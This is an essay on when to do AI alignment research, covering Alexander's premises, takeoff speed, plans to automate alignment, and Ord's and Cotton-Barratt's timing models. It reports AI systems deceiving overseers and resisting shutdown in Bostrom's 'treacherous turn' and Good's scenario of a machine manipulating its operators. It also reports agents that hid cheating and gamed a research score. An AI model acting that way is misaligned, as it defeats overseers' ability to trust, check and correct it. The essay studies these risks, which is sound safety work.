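Scott Alexander gave the argument a more explicit form in 2015 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He reduced it to five premises:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on its having goals aligned with ours.
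4. People can do useful research now that improves the chances of getting those goals right.
5. They probably should do it now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is clear and present.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three premises and about 50% confident in each of the last two. If we treat each figure as the chance that a premise is true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is at least 0.95³ × 0.5², or about 21%.

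That may be enough for a decision if the research is cheap and the danger is extinction, though it would be a poor result for a proof. Alexander pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as everyone in history had spent on AI risk. The comparison justifies a small budget, but Alexander wanted to show that the work was as important as curing diseases or detecting asteroids, so he needed better support for the fourth and fifth premises. His readers also doubted those two. Few seriously disputed the first three, but many saw no point in worrying yet.

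### Turing and the locked box

The readers compared AI risk to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box so German spies couldn't read them. Work on AI risk in 2015 might one day look just as silly.

Alexander replied that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of the proposal. The aim in 2015 was to understand problems that affect very broad classes of minds, such as every system that learns from rewards, not to write an artificial conscience for engineers to install in an AI in 2075. He compared this to physics. If engineers in 2100 learn to build ships that approach the speed of light, and the fate of the Earth depends on having faster ones by 2120, they will be glad that somebody has already discovered relativity, because otherwise they might spend half of those 20 years debating basic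 physics.

Work done in 1945 partly supports this reply. That September, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, completed a classified report proving what a cipher needs to be unbreakable, however much computing power an attacker has. His proof still holds, but it did little to prevent hacking, because most intruders exploit faulty software and careless users, which Shannon could not study before modern software and networks existed. Early theory can last, but it may cover only a small part of the eventual problem.

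Stuart Russell quotes Turing in IEEE Spectrum as suggesting that people might control intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, although Turing didn't put much faith in the idea. In 1970 Good explained how this could fail. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he warned that the machine could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, then replace them with robots.

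Good found this flaw by reasoning alone, long before anyone could test the method on a real system, which supports Alexander's fourth premise. But it is easier to find a flaw than to invent something better, and Good's advice was only to keep an eye on the machines' motivation.

### The treacherous turn

Even if early research is possible, later generations might do it better, since they will have real systems to study. Alexander gave three reasons for not leaving the work to them. The first is that what they see may mislead them. He took this idea from Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a "treacherous turn". It could happen like this:

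1. AI systems drive cars and control weapons. They sometimes cause accidents through poor judgement, but the accidents become rarer as the systems improve.
2. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. They have good data to support this, and those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong.
3. Researchers build a more general AI and test it in isolation. It cooperates, and does so more reliably as it becomes more intelligent.
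4. Its goals differ from theirs, but while it is weak, cooperation is the best way for it to achieve them. People would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved.
5. The researchers release it. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it has a better way to achieve its goals than cooperation, and its behaviour changes without warning.

The AI's goals stay the same, and only its options change. The reference entry *Treacherous Turn* identifies two thresholds at which this can happen. One is when the AI can take what it wants by force instead of trading for it, and the other is when it can resist attempts to shut it down or give it new goals.

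The AI need not plan any deception at the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being helpful and making money, so everybody is satisfied. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is.

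More testing may not help. Suppose that out of 100 possible AI designs, 70 are safe, 20 have faults that show up in tests, and 10 are treacherous, meaning they will behave well until they are powerful. Each round of tests catches half of the remaining designs with visible faults. After ten rounds those designs have almost disappeared, leaving 70 safe designs and 10 treacherous ones. The chance that a surviving design is safe has risen from 70% to 87.5%. A thousand more rounds will not raise it further, because the safe and treacherous designs give the same results. Researchers who treat every successful test as fresh evidence will become much too confident.

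Alexander found a parallel in evolution. Heroin affects rats much as it affects people, and animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve a defence against it. They never did, because until recently no animal was intelligent enough to make pure heroin. The brain had worked well in every previous species, but it had a dangerous weakness that emerged only in a species able to exploit it. An AI design might likewise work at a dog's level of intelligence and at a human's, then fail at the next level.

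On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher predicted that critics would attack Bostrom's reasoning as a weak point. One difficulty is that evidence from behaviour cannot test the theory, since a safe AI and a treacherous one both behave well. Researchers might still tell the two apart by examining how a system works internally, or by proving something about its design.

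Alexander concluded that the treacherous turn will doom anyone who waits for AI to exist and then tries to correct its faults by trial and error. This is a good reason to distrust trial and error, but it doesn't show that people must find a better method decades in advance. A later generation will also know Bostrom's argument, and it will have real systems to examine. The better method has to exist before AI can hide its aims and resist correction, which might require starting 40 years ahead or only five.

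### Running out of time

Alexander's second reason is that the takeoff could be abrupt. He pointed out that even an AI of human intelligence, given a calculator, an encyclopedia and extra storage, would have instant arithmetic, vast knowledge and a photographic memory. With enough processors to think a hundred times faster, it would need only about 15 minutes to solve a problem that takes a person a whole day. If it then learned computer science, it might set off an intelligence explosion. Engineers who had planned to test the first human-level AI thoroughly might face a superintelligence before they had solved any of the alignment problems.

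He also offered a thought experiment in which an animal with 200 eyes would dominate the world forever, but 199 eyes would be no more useful than two. The first eye is difficult to evolve and more are easy to add, yet evolution might still take ages to reach 200 because the steps in between would bring no advantage. The same may be true of intelligence, since evolution needed only a few million years to get from an ape's brain to a human one. In that case, building an AI about as clever as a rat might already require most of the discoveries needed for superintelligence. People who judged progress by that AI's poor performance would greatly overestimate how long they had.

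The third reason is that hard problems take a long time to solve. A survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller had given 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, which was then 25 years away. Alexander contrasted this with the 345 years in which philosophers had found no general solution to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. An AI that accepted such reasoning would be easy to manipulate with extravagant promises or threats.

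This is a weak measure of difficulty, because few of them treated the problem as urgent. A funded team might do more in five years than they did in three centuries. The history of AI supports Alexander better. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a field, hoped for significant progress on language and several other problems in two months. Machines took more than 60 years to use language fluently. If experts can be so wrong about a problem they chose to work on, a plan that leaves just enough time for alignment is reckless, and 11 of Alexander's 25 years have already passed.

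Russell expressed the same worry as a joke in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Russell said that humanity had "returned to the office".

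The joke works because nobody would ignore such a message just because the aliens were 30 to 50 years away. But it relies on several assumptions that people who favour waiting reject. The aliens announce themselves, give a fairly definite date and are certain to come. They also arrive at full strength, so people can't practise on weaker ones first. And people have no control over whether the aliens set out, whereas AI arrives only if people build it. The comparison is a good answer to someone who accepts a forecast of 30 to 50 years and still sees no reason to act, but it can't persuade someone who rejects the forecast.

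In IEEE Spectrum, Russell added to his asteroid example that nobody can say in advance how much time a solution will need. This uncertainty is a reason to start sooner, even if the date of the danger is known exactly.

### Habits and techniques that are hard to change

Two further arguments rest on path dependence, the way early choices limit what people can do later. More money or talent might make up for a late start on research, but might not undo habits and methods that a whole field already relies on.

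The first argument is that a culture of caution can take decades to build. In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Sotala argued that AI researchers need to put safety first as a matter of habit. He thought this habit develops only through decades of patient effort or after a sudden catastrophe. Environmentalists had warned about climate change for decades before others began to take them seriously. The engineers who designed Chernobyl, and the operators who began the fatal experiment there, did not have this habit.

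A few careful researchers would not be enough, because investors who have heard only about the benefits of AI will press for progress and can replace a researcher who refuses with one who worries less. Sotala also repeated Yudkowsky's observation that AI researchers hardly discussed the dangers even when they believed AI was close. If that is right, the approach of AGI will not by itself make people cautious.

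Russell made a similar point against Pinker, who trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with AI. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people who point out what could go wrong and find ways to prevent it, so its existence can't be a reason for them to keep quiet. He also showed how badly learning from catastrophe can set an industry back. From 1991 to 2010, the nuclear industry added new capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate it had reached just before Chernobyl.

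Sotala's figure of "decades" is based on a few examples, and other professions may have learned faster. But even if the real figure is 15 years, a generation that waits for accepted signs of danger could easily run out of time to prepare.

The second argument is about methods. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) feared that AI might mature around techniques that nobody could make safe. His main examples were neural networks and evolutionary programming. Users of a neural network have no idea how it reaches its decisions. Evolutionary programming produces code by random variation and selection. The code usually does what people ask under the conditions they have tested, but it may also do other things.

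In Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario, anyone can combine powerful, publicly available techniques into a dangerous AI, but nobody can build a safe one without redoing 30 years of research. He compared the people who improved these techniques for decades without thinking about superintelligence to the programmers who stored years as two digits and so created the expensive Y2K problem.

Part of this has come true. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and researchers still can't fully explain how they reach their decisions. It is still unclear whether anyone can make them safe. The Y2K comparison also offers some support for waiting, because programmers did most of the repairs shortly before the deadline and avoided disaster. But they knew the exact date and how to store a year in four digits. In 2006 nobody could name a safe technique that would also lead to general intelligence,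 so it is hard to say what the field should have done differently. The argument is more useful for choices that developers have yet to make, such as whether future systems will reason in language that people can read.

### Gradual takeoff and the danger of proving too much

Only one of the arguments for starting early fails completely if takeoff is gradual, so expecting a gradual takeoff is not enough to dismiss the whole case. This matters if the blogger Nathan Taylor, whom Alexander quotes, was right to suspect that most debates about AI risk were really about whether takeoff would be abrupt or gradual.

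| Argument | If takeoff is gradual | When it tells people to start |
|---|---|---|
| People correct fast machines too late | Weaker, but a single system can still act too fast | As machines begin to outpace human checks |
| Treacherous turn | Weaker, because failed deceptions may reveal it | Before AI can hide its aims |
| Abrupt takeoff | Fails | Once human-level AI has a serious chance of arriving without warning |
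| Hard problems take time | Holds | As far ahead as the research requires |
| Culture of caution | Holds, although small accidents may teach people sooner | Perhaps a few decades ahead |
| Unsafe techniques | Mostly holds | Before the field commits itself |
| Alien message | Weaker, because people can learn from early systems | A few decades ahead |

The risk of a treacherous turn depends on the speed of takeoff. In Bostrom's story, the AI has a spotless record until it strikes. During a gradual takeoff, developers would probably build many systems clever enough to try deception but not clever enough to succeed, like the AI agents that hid their cheating in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. Because of these failed attempts, the later generation's evidence may be less misleading than Bostrom feared. It could still mislead people if developers removed the deceptions they could see and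 took the remaining good behaviour as proof of safety.

Yudkowsky's argument about techniques also becomes somewhat weaker. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself repeatedly while preserving its goals exactly. That ability would be essential in a rapid intelligence explosion, but less important if people had time to inspect and correct each generation of systems. They would still have to work with whatever methods the field had adopted.

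Arguments that still hold if takeoff is gradual can have the opposite fault of applying however far off the singularity is. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would become the masters of the world "in the course of ages". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he called for people to destroy every one of them. Alexander's first three premises were as true then as in 2015, and extinction would have been just as bad, but no Victorian could have done useful research on alignment. Someone who argues only from the size of the stakes, or who cites Pascal's Wager to show that a problem may take centuries to solve, would have to tell the Victorians to start anyway.

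The fourth premise prevents this mistake because it requires work that people can do now. The results must also last until somebody needs them, which is very difficult for a culture of caution. Researchers who adopted one 300 years too early would have to pass it on through about ten generations with no danger in sight. Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was worth attention because the consequences would be so large. His argument avoids the mistake in a different way, since it does not hold when the chance is practically zero, as it was in 1863.

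Given these limits, most of the arguments support starting a few decades before the danger, or earlier if nobody can rule out a surprise. Someone certain that AGI was centuries away would have little reason to do more than keep watch, as Hanson recommends.

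## The case for leaving the work to future AI systems

A newer argument for waiting is that future AI systems will be better placed to do the work than a later generation of people. Its supporters expect these systems to become able to do decades of safety research in months. The argument doesn't depend on the singularity being far off, so even someone who expects AGI within five years can accept it. The leading AI companies have built it into their safety plans.

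### OpenAI's plan and what followed

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to steer or control such a system. Existing training methods relied on people to judge an AI's answers, which people can't do reliably when the AI is much cleverer than they are. OpenAI therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with one of the team's two leaders, adds that the automated researcher must be trustworthy.

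The first automated researcher would itself need to be aligned. To align it, OpenAI proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them.

OpenAI gave the project four years, until July 2027, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. In February 2025, Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* still described automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

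Ajeya Cotra advised a large funder of AI safety research and now works at METR, a group that measures AI abilities. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she said that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give AI a growing role in making later AI safe. Some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a "crunch time", when AI rapidly speeds up AI research and people must redirect much of AI's labour to protection.

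### How much of the work would come late

The argument has four steps:

1. AI will be able to do useful safety research before it is able to overpower people.
2. Developers can then run a great many copies of it, so the supply of research labour will grow enormously.
3. Problems that would take today's researchers decades will take months.
4. Most of the safety work that anyone does before the danger will therefore come near the end, and work done today will add little to the total.

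Under the earlier inequality, waiting would still be safe with a warning time *W* of only a year if AI cut the lead time *L* to a few months and people acted at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give growth rates that help test the fourth step. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together these trends could support 25 times as many AI systems doing research each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

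Suppose 1,000 people work on safety for ten years and produce 10,000 researcher-years of work. AI then matches their combined yearly output, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year until it is too late to act. The people keep working, and *t* years after matching them, AI will have added 1,000 × (25^*t* − 1) / ln 25 researcher-years.

| Time from AI matching the researchers to the deadline | Work done by AI (researcher-years) | AI's share of all safety work done in time |
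|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,200 | 11% |
| 12 months | 7,500 | 40% |
| 24 months | 194,000 | 94% |

The fourth step is right if people have two years, and a decade of human work then adds little to the total. With only one year, that decade is still more than half of all the work done. People who planned on two years and got one would lose 96% of the AI labour they had counted on, because nearly all of it would have come in the second year.

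The starting numbers are invented. The growth rate is a 2025 estimate, and a shortage of chips could slow growth. If AI systems became much better than people at research, the totals would be higher. The example also assumes that all research hours are interchangeable and that developers give safety research a steady share of their AI labour. Critics of the plan doubt both assumptions.

### The conditions for success

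In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the second, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe, measure how dangerous those systems are, and hold back development when necessary. He argues that the plan requires the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

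The best time to leave safety research to AI is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically if people can get it to do its best work, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. One strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, learn to get useful work out of the AI, and then do a huge amount of safety research.

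Carlsmith doesn't assume that there will be a sweet spot, in which AI is much help but can't yet overpower people. AI might become able to overpower people first, or development might move so fast that the sweet spot lasts only weeks. Better precautions can widen it, such as computer security that stops an AI from easily copying itself elsewhere, but somebody has to take them beforehand.

Cotra similarly thinks the period of useful AI must last at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown, and that people must notice it coming. If an AI went from ordinary to superintelligent within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

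AI's abilities could also arrive in an unlucky order. Cotra imagines systems that are brilliant at making AI learn faster but poor at everything else, including safety research. People would know they had six months left but have no useful help. One reason to take this seriously, which her interviewer Rob Wiblin describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, is that AI improves fastest at tasks that give plenty of feedback on success, such as programming, because developers can train it automatically on the results. Moral philosophy and treaty design give very little feedback.

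Cotra replies that much safety research closely resembles the rest of machine learning research, and that AI already greatly speeds up the work of her friends who do it. Once AI is good at AI research, people could also use it to train systems in the skills they lack. This makes leaving the work to future AI systems more plausible for technical alignment than for politics.

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the plan and would leave the work to more intelligent humans instead. According to Carlsmith, they held in early 2024 that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That would probably take a long time, so their approach would require a long halt in AI development. Carlsmith thinks giving up on AI's help now would be extremely foolish, partly because he doubts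 that such a halt is achievable.

### Trusting the helpers

One objection is that people would be relying on untrusted systems to make AI trustworthy. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who called this an "ordering error" in 2024 because people need to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it.

Giving the AI other work doesn't avoid the problem. Wiblin suggested that alignment was the worst use of a system that might be hostile, but Cotra disagreed. A misaligned AI that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon would have as much reason to do bad work on vaccines as on alignment. It would also have reason to sabotage tools that help people think more clearly, because they might then realise it was misaligned.

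The plan's defenders answer that trust comes in degrees. An AI that can do a week's programming but has no interesting ideas of its own could still speed up safety work a good deal, with people choosing the questions and checking the answers. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems without being sure of their motives.

She also describes the resulting dilemma. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking less may give the AI the power to take over. In the 12-month example above, AI is doing the work of 25,000 researchers by the end, so each of the 1,000 people would have to check the work of 25, rising to 625 after 24 months. People would therefore be least able to supervise the AI when the plan offers the greatest benefit, and by then they would need good reasons to trust it.

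### Recognising bad research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that even an honest AI might produce poor research that people can't recognise as poor. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The client doesn't understand why this is impossible, so he would never know if an unscrupulous expert sold him something that only looked right.

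Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment to AI will be like a client who can't judge an expert's work. He imagines somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Trial and error can't fix this mistake, because nobody knows anything has gone wrong. He proposes that people become more expert in alignment now, so even those who intend to rely on AI later have a reason to start early.

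A reviewer replies beneath Wentworth's essay that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing one, and that otherwise someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. But the reviewer concedes that an AI trained to explain itself well on familiar subjects might not do so on alignment, where people are poor judges. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests starting with research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. AI could do much of this research, and the results could help people automate the rest safely.

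Experiments at Anthropic show how far AI has come in doing research whose results can be checked. In July 2025 the company tested whether an AI agent could identify a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The agent could question the model and use tools to examine its internal workings. It identified the goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

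The second experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gave AI a more open-ended research problem. A weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. The researcher has to find a training method that lets the stronger model outperform the weak one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

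Two human researchers spent seven days on promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies did about 800 hours of research in total, which cost about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming. When the researchers tried a method on one of Anthropic's commercial models with its usual training system, they found no statistically significant improvement.

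Some of the agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the pupil to choose that answer. Another ran the code in the programming problems to find out which answers were right. Anthropic's researchers caught these tricks because they understood the problem well.

These results strongly support the first step of the argument, since AI clearly outperformed people on a real alignment problem at low cost. They are weaker evidence against Wentworth's view, because the agents could use a score to check whether each idea worked, and nobody has such a score for aligning a superintelligence. Even with a score, the agents found ways to do well on it that would have been useless in practice.

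### Racing against faster AI development

AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Wiblin reports Anthropic's claim that Claude already writes 80% of the company's code. The outcome then depends on how developers divide AI labour between safety research and AI development.

Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies won't redirect enough of their AI labour to safety. They face great pressure from competitors, and when she gave the interview none had stated in their plans what share would go to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able AI workers might put only 100 on the problem, or 0.1%. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power, and the same share of these workers would be 20,000. She would like companies to report the share and raise it gradually, because a large organisation is unlikely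 to make a huge change in the middle of a race. A legal minimum would be hard to enforce, since inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research.

Steven Byrnes had described the problem of relying on a last-minute effort before OpenAI announced its plan. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he accepts that some work must wait until the end, such as checking what would happen if any given line of the final code had a bug. He also accepts that researchers will know more by then. But he thinks they will be much worse placed in other ways:

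- If they delay, somebody less careful will probably deploy AGI first.
- They may see an AI deceive people without knowing how to stop it, or find a remedy that only teaches it to deceive better.
- They may discover that the whole approach is wrong when there is no time to start again. By then no safer approach could catch up.
- Some work takes years however many people do it. New concepts need time to mature, and Byrnes notes that stubborn opponents of evolution and plate tectonics had to die before everyone accepted those theories.

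Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers can use extra computing power to give each AI researcher more thinking time. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do a year's reasoning in about a week. It couldn't speed up a long experiment or a parliamentary debate as much, so work that depends on them would still take years.

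Some people conclude that the endgame should come sooner, while careful companies are still among the leaders. A commenter on Byrnes's essay guessed that if it began immediately, with three leading companies, one of them devoted to safety, about a third of automated research might go to safety. After two more years and several new competitors, the share might fall to an eighth. Both guesses look very generous compared with Cotra's figure of 0.1%. Byrnes compares hurrying to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some years, then waking them to do the same job.

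A slower transition would help more. Cotra expects about a year between the automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI, and would prefer 10 or 20 years. She would rather see gradual progress than a decade-long pause followed by a sudden jump. Carlsmith sees an argument for saving any slowdown for the period when AI can make good use of the extra time. But he adds that earlier practice might make a later slowdown easier, and that people have good reason to doubt companies that race towards danger while promising to slow down at the last moment.

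### Problems that cannot wait for AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether any problem except alignment would need work before people have a superintelligence they can trust. A sceptic could say no, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one would solve them.

They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster than people do, human drug research today brings benefits only until that AI arrives. Nanotechnology will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

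Other problems arise before AI can solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Nobody could then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would own it.

A problem may also arise late but be solvable only early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives serve for years, so decisions made well before an intelligence explosion may determine who is in charge during it.

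Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner will have no reason to share. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them.

Early work can also make AI's help arrive sooner. People can collect the data that AI will need for a particular problem, or change the rules that keep officials from using the best models. In the earlier example, if the 12-month period started three months sooner and the deadline stayed the same, AI would do about 17,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline instead of 7,500.

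People can leave parts of alignment to AI systems weaker than a superintelligence once they have learned to use those systems safely and to judge what they produce. They can't leave the problem to an aligned superintelligence, because they would have to solve it before they could build one.

Cotra advises people to specialise now in what will be hardest for AI to do later, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. The published summary of her interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), adds that ideas such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI need years to become familiar. Wiblin imagined an AI that could design the ideal device against a new biological weapon but could not help people manufacture the ten billion they would need.

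## How to divide work between now and later

Whether to start now or wait may depend on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should do some kinds early and leave others until the danger is close. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord's essay covers such risks in general, with AI as the main example.

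### Ord's five effects

Ord's argument for delay is that the further off a danger is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may later become clear that AI was not the greatest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, with better information.

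Four other effects favour an early start:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether an effort is going in the wrong direction and correcting it. If a movement is training specialists to fight the wrong danger, each year of delay produces more of them.
- *Self-improvement* means lasting gains in ability that cost little to keep up. A degree is worth more at the beginning of a career than near the end, and an organisation that lowers its risk of collapse benefits for as long as it exists.
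- *Growth* means using work now to get more work later. Invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.
- *Serial depth* is the number of steps that people must complete one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra workers cannot build the tenth storey before the ninth.

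Ord was least sure about serial depth. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead. Byrnes pointed out that new scientific ideas can take longer to mature, but nobody has measured how many such ideas alignment needs.

Ord guessed that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while early work on growing the effort or choosing its direction might be worth ten times as much. If he meant both figures as comparisons with later research, an early hour of recruiting would be worth more than 100 early hours of specific research. He called the figures plausible but gave no data for them. The general idea is easier to defend than the numbers, because money, influence and trained people remain useful even if the danger differs from what anyone expected.

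He made an exception for some early object-level work, or work on the danger itself. It can show whether the risk is credible and which parts matter most. It can also make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, and give a movement something concrete to show donors. In all these cases, its main value is its effect on later work.

Ord relied on Bostrom and Müller's survey, which gave a median date of 2040, and recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more research on specific dangers in later decades. That first decade ended in 2024. Anyone who still cites Ord's essay as a reason to postpone alignment research has to explain why the danger looks as distant now as it did then.

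### A break-even point

An example with made-up conditions shows how far Ord's guess about nearsightedness could support waiting. Suppose a researcher can do a piece of work now or later, but not both. Later work is worth 1 if it is done before the event and nothing if the event comes first, which has probability *q*. Work done now is worth a fraction *f*. Waiting is then worth 1 − *q* on average, so it is better than starting now when *q* is below 1 − *f*.

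If *f* is one tenth, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above 90%. If *f* is one half, the threshold falls to 50%. So on Ord's guess, even someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive first should put off the research.

That conclusion depends on early work being worth the same whenever the event comes, which contradicts the idea of nearsightedness. If AGI is five years away, researchers today can see it fairly clearly. Their work may also count for more in that case, because few other people will have had time to do any. If early work is worth *a* when the event comes first, and still *f* when it does not, then waiting is better only when *q* is below (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* + *a*). In the table, *f* stays at one tenth.

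| Value of early work if the event comes first (*a*) | Waiting wins if the chance of being too late is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 15% |

The illustration also leaves out growth, serial depth and the possibility that later work needs to build on earlier work. It assumes people can save working time for later, when they can save only money. A researcher who waits has to do something else in the meantime, so preparing now should be compared with that other activity.

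### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared AI safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at it arriving "later", in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone then thought the later period much more likely. Cotton-Barratt argued that likelihood alone should not decide how to divide the work, because many people would have a chance to prepare for a late arrival, but only people already at work could prepare for an early one.

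The argument depends on how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason for this. Suppose a problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, but people can't guess even the number of digits in that amount, which might be 10 researcher-years or 100,000. It is then reasonable to give each tenfold range the same probability, so that 10 to 100 is as likely as 10,000 to 100,000.

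There are four such ranges between 10 and 100,000, so each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when people have already done 100, and about 0.011 when they have done 1,000. The value of an extra researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total.

The rule fails when people know more about the problem. For example, if alignment needs at least 10,000 researcher-years of unavoidable routine work, extra effort on an early scenario with time for only 2,000 achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

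The first model follows from it in three steps. Write S for the problem of an early arrival and L for a late one.

1. The value of a little extra work on a problem is the chance *p* that people will face it, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra work solves it.
2. That second chance *m* is proportional to *n* / *r*. Here *n* is the relevance of work done now, which allows for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer.
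3. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

 *v*(S) / *v*(L) = *p*(S) / *p*(L) × *n*(S) / *n*(L) × *r*(L) / *r*(S)

The last ratio is upside down because extra work is worth less where there will be more of it.

The second model allows for growth. It assumes that work attracts more work, so the total on each problem rises exponentially, and anyone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher ever after. Under the logarithmic rule, 1% more work adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is near or far, so the deadline drops out of the formula. The value of a unit of work then depends on how large a percentage it adds to *h*, the work that people have already done:

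*v*(S) / *v*(L) = *p*(S) / *p*(L) × *h*(L) / *h*(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work in the end, late to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

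With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two, and concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better. But the estimates varied widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest.

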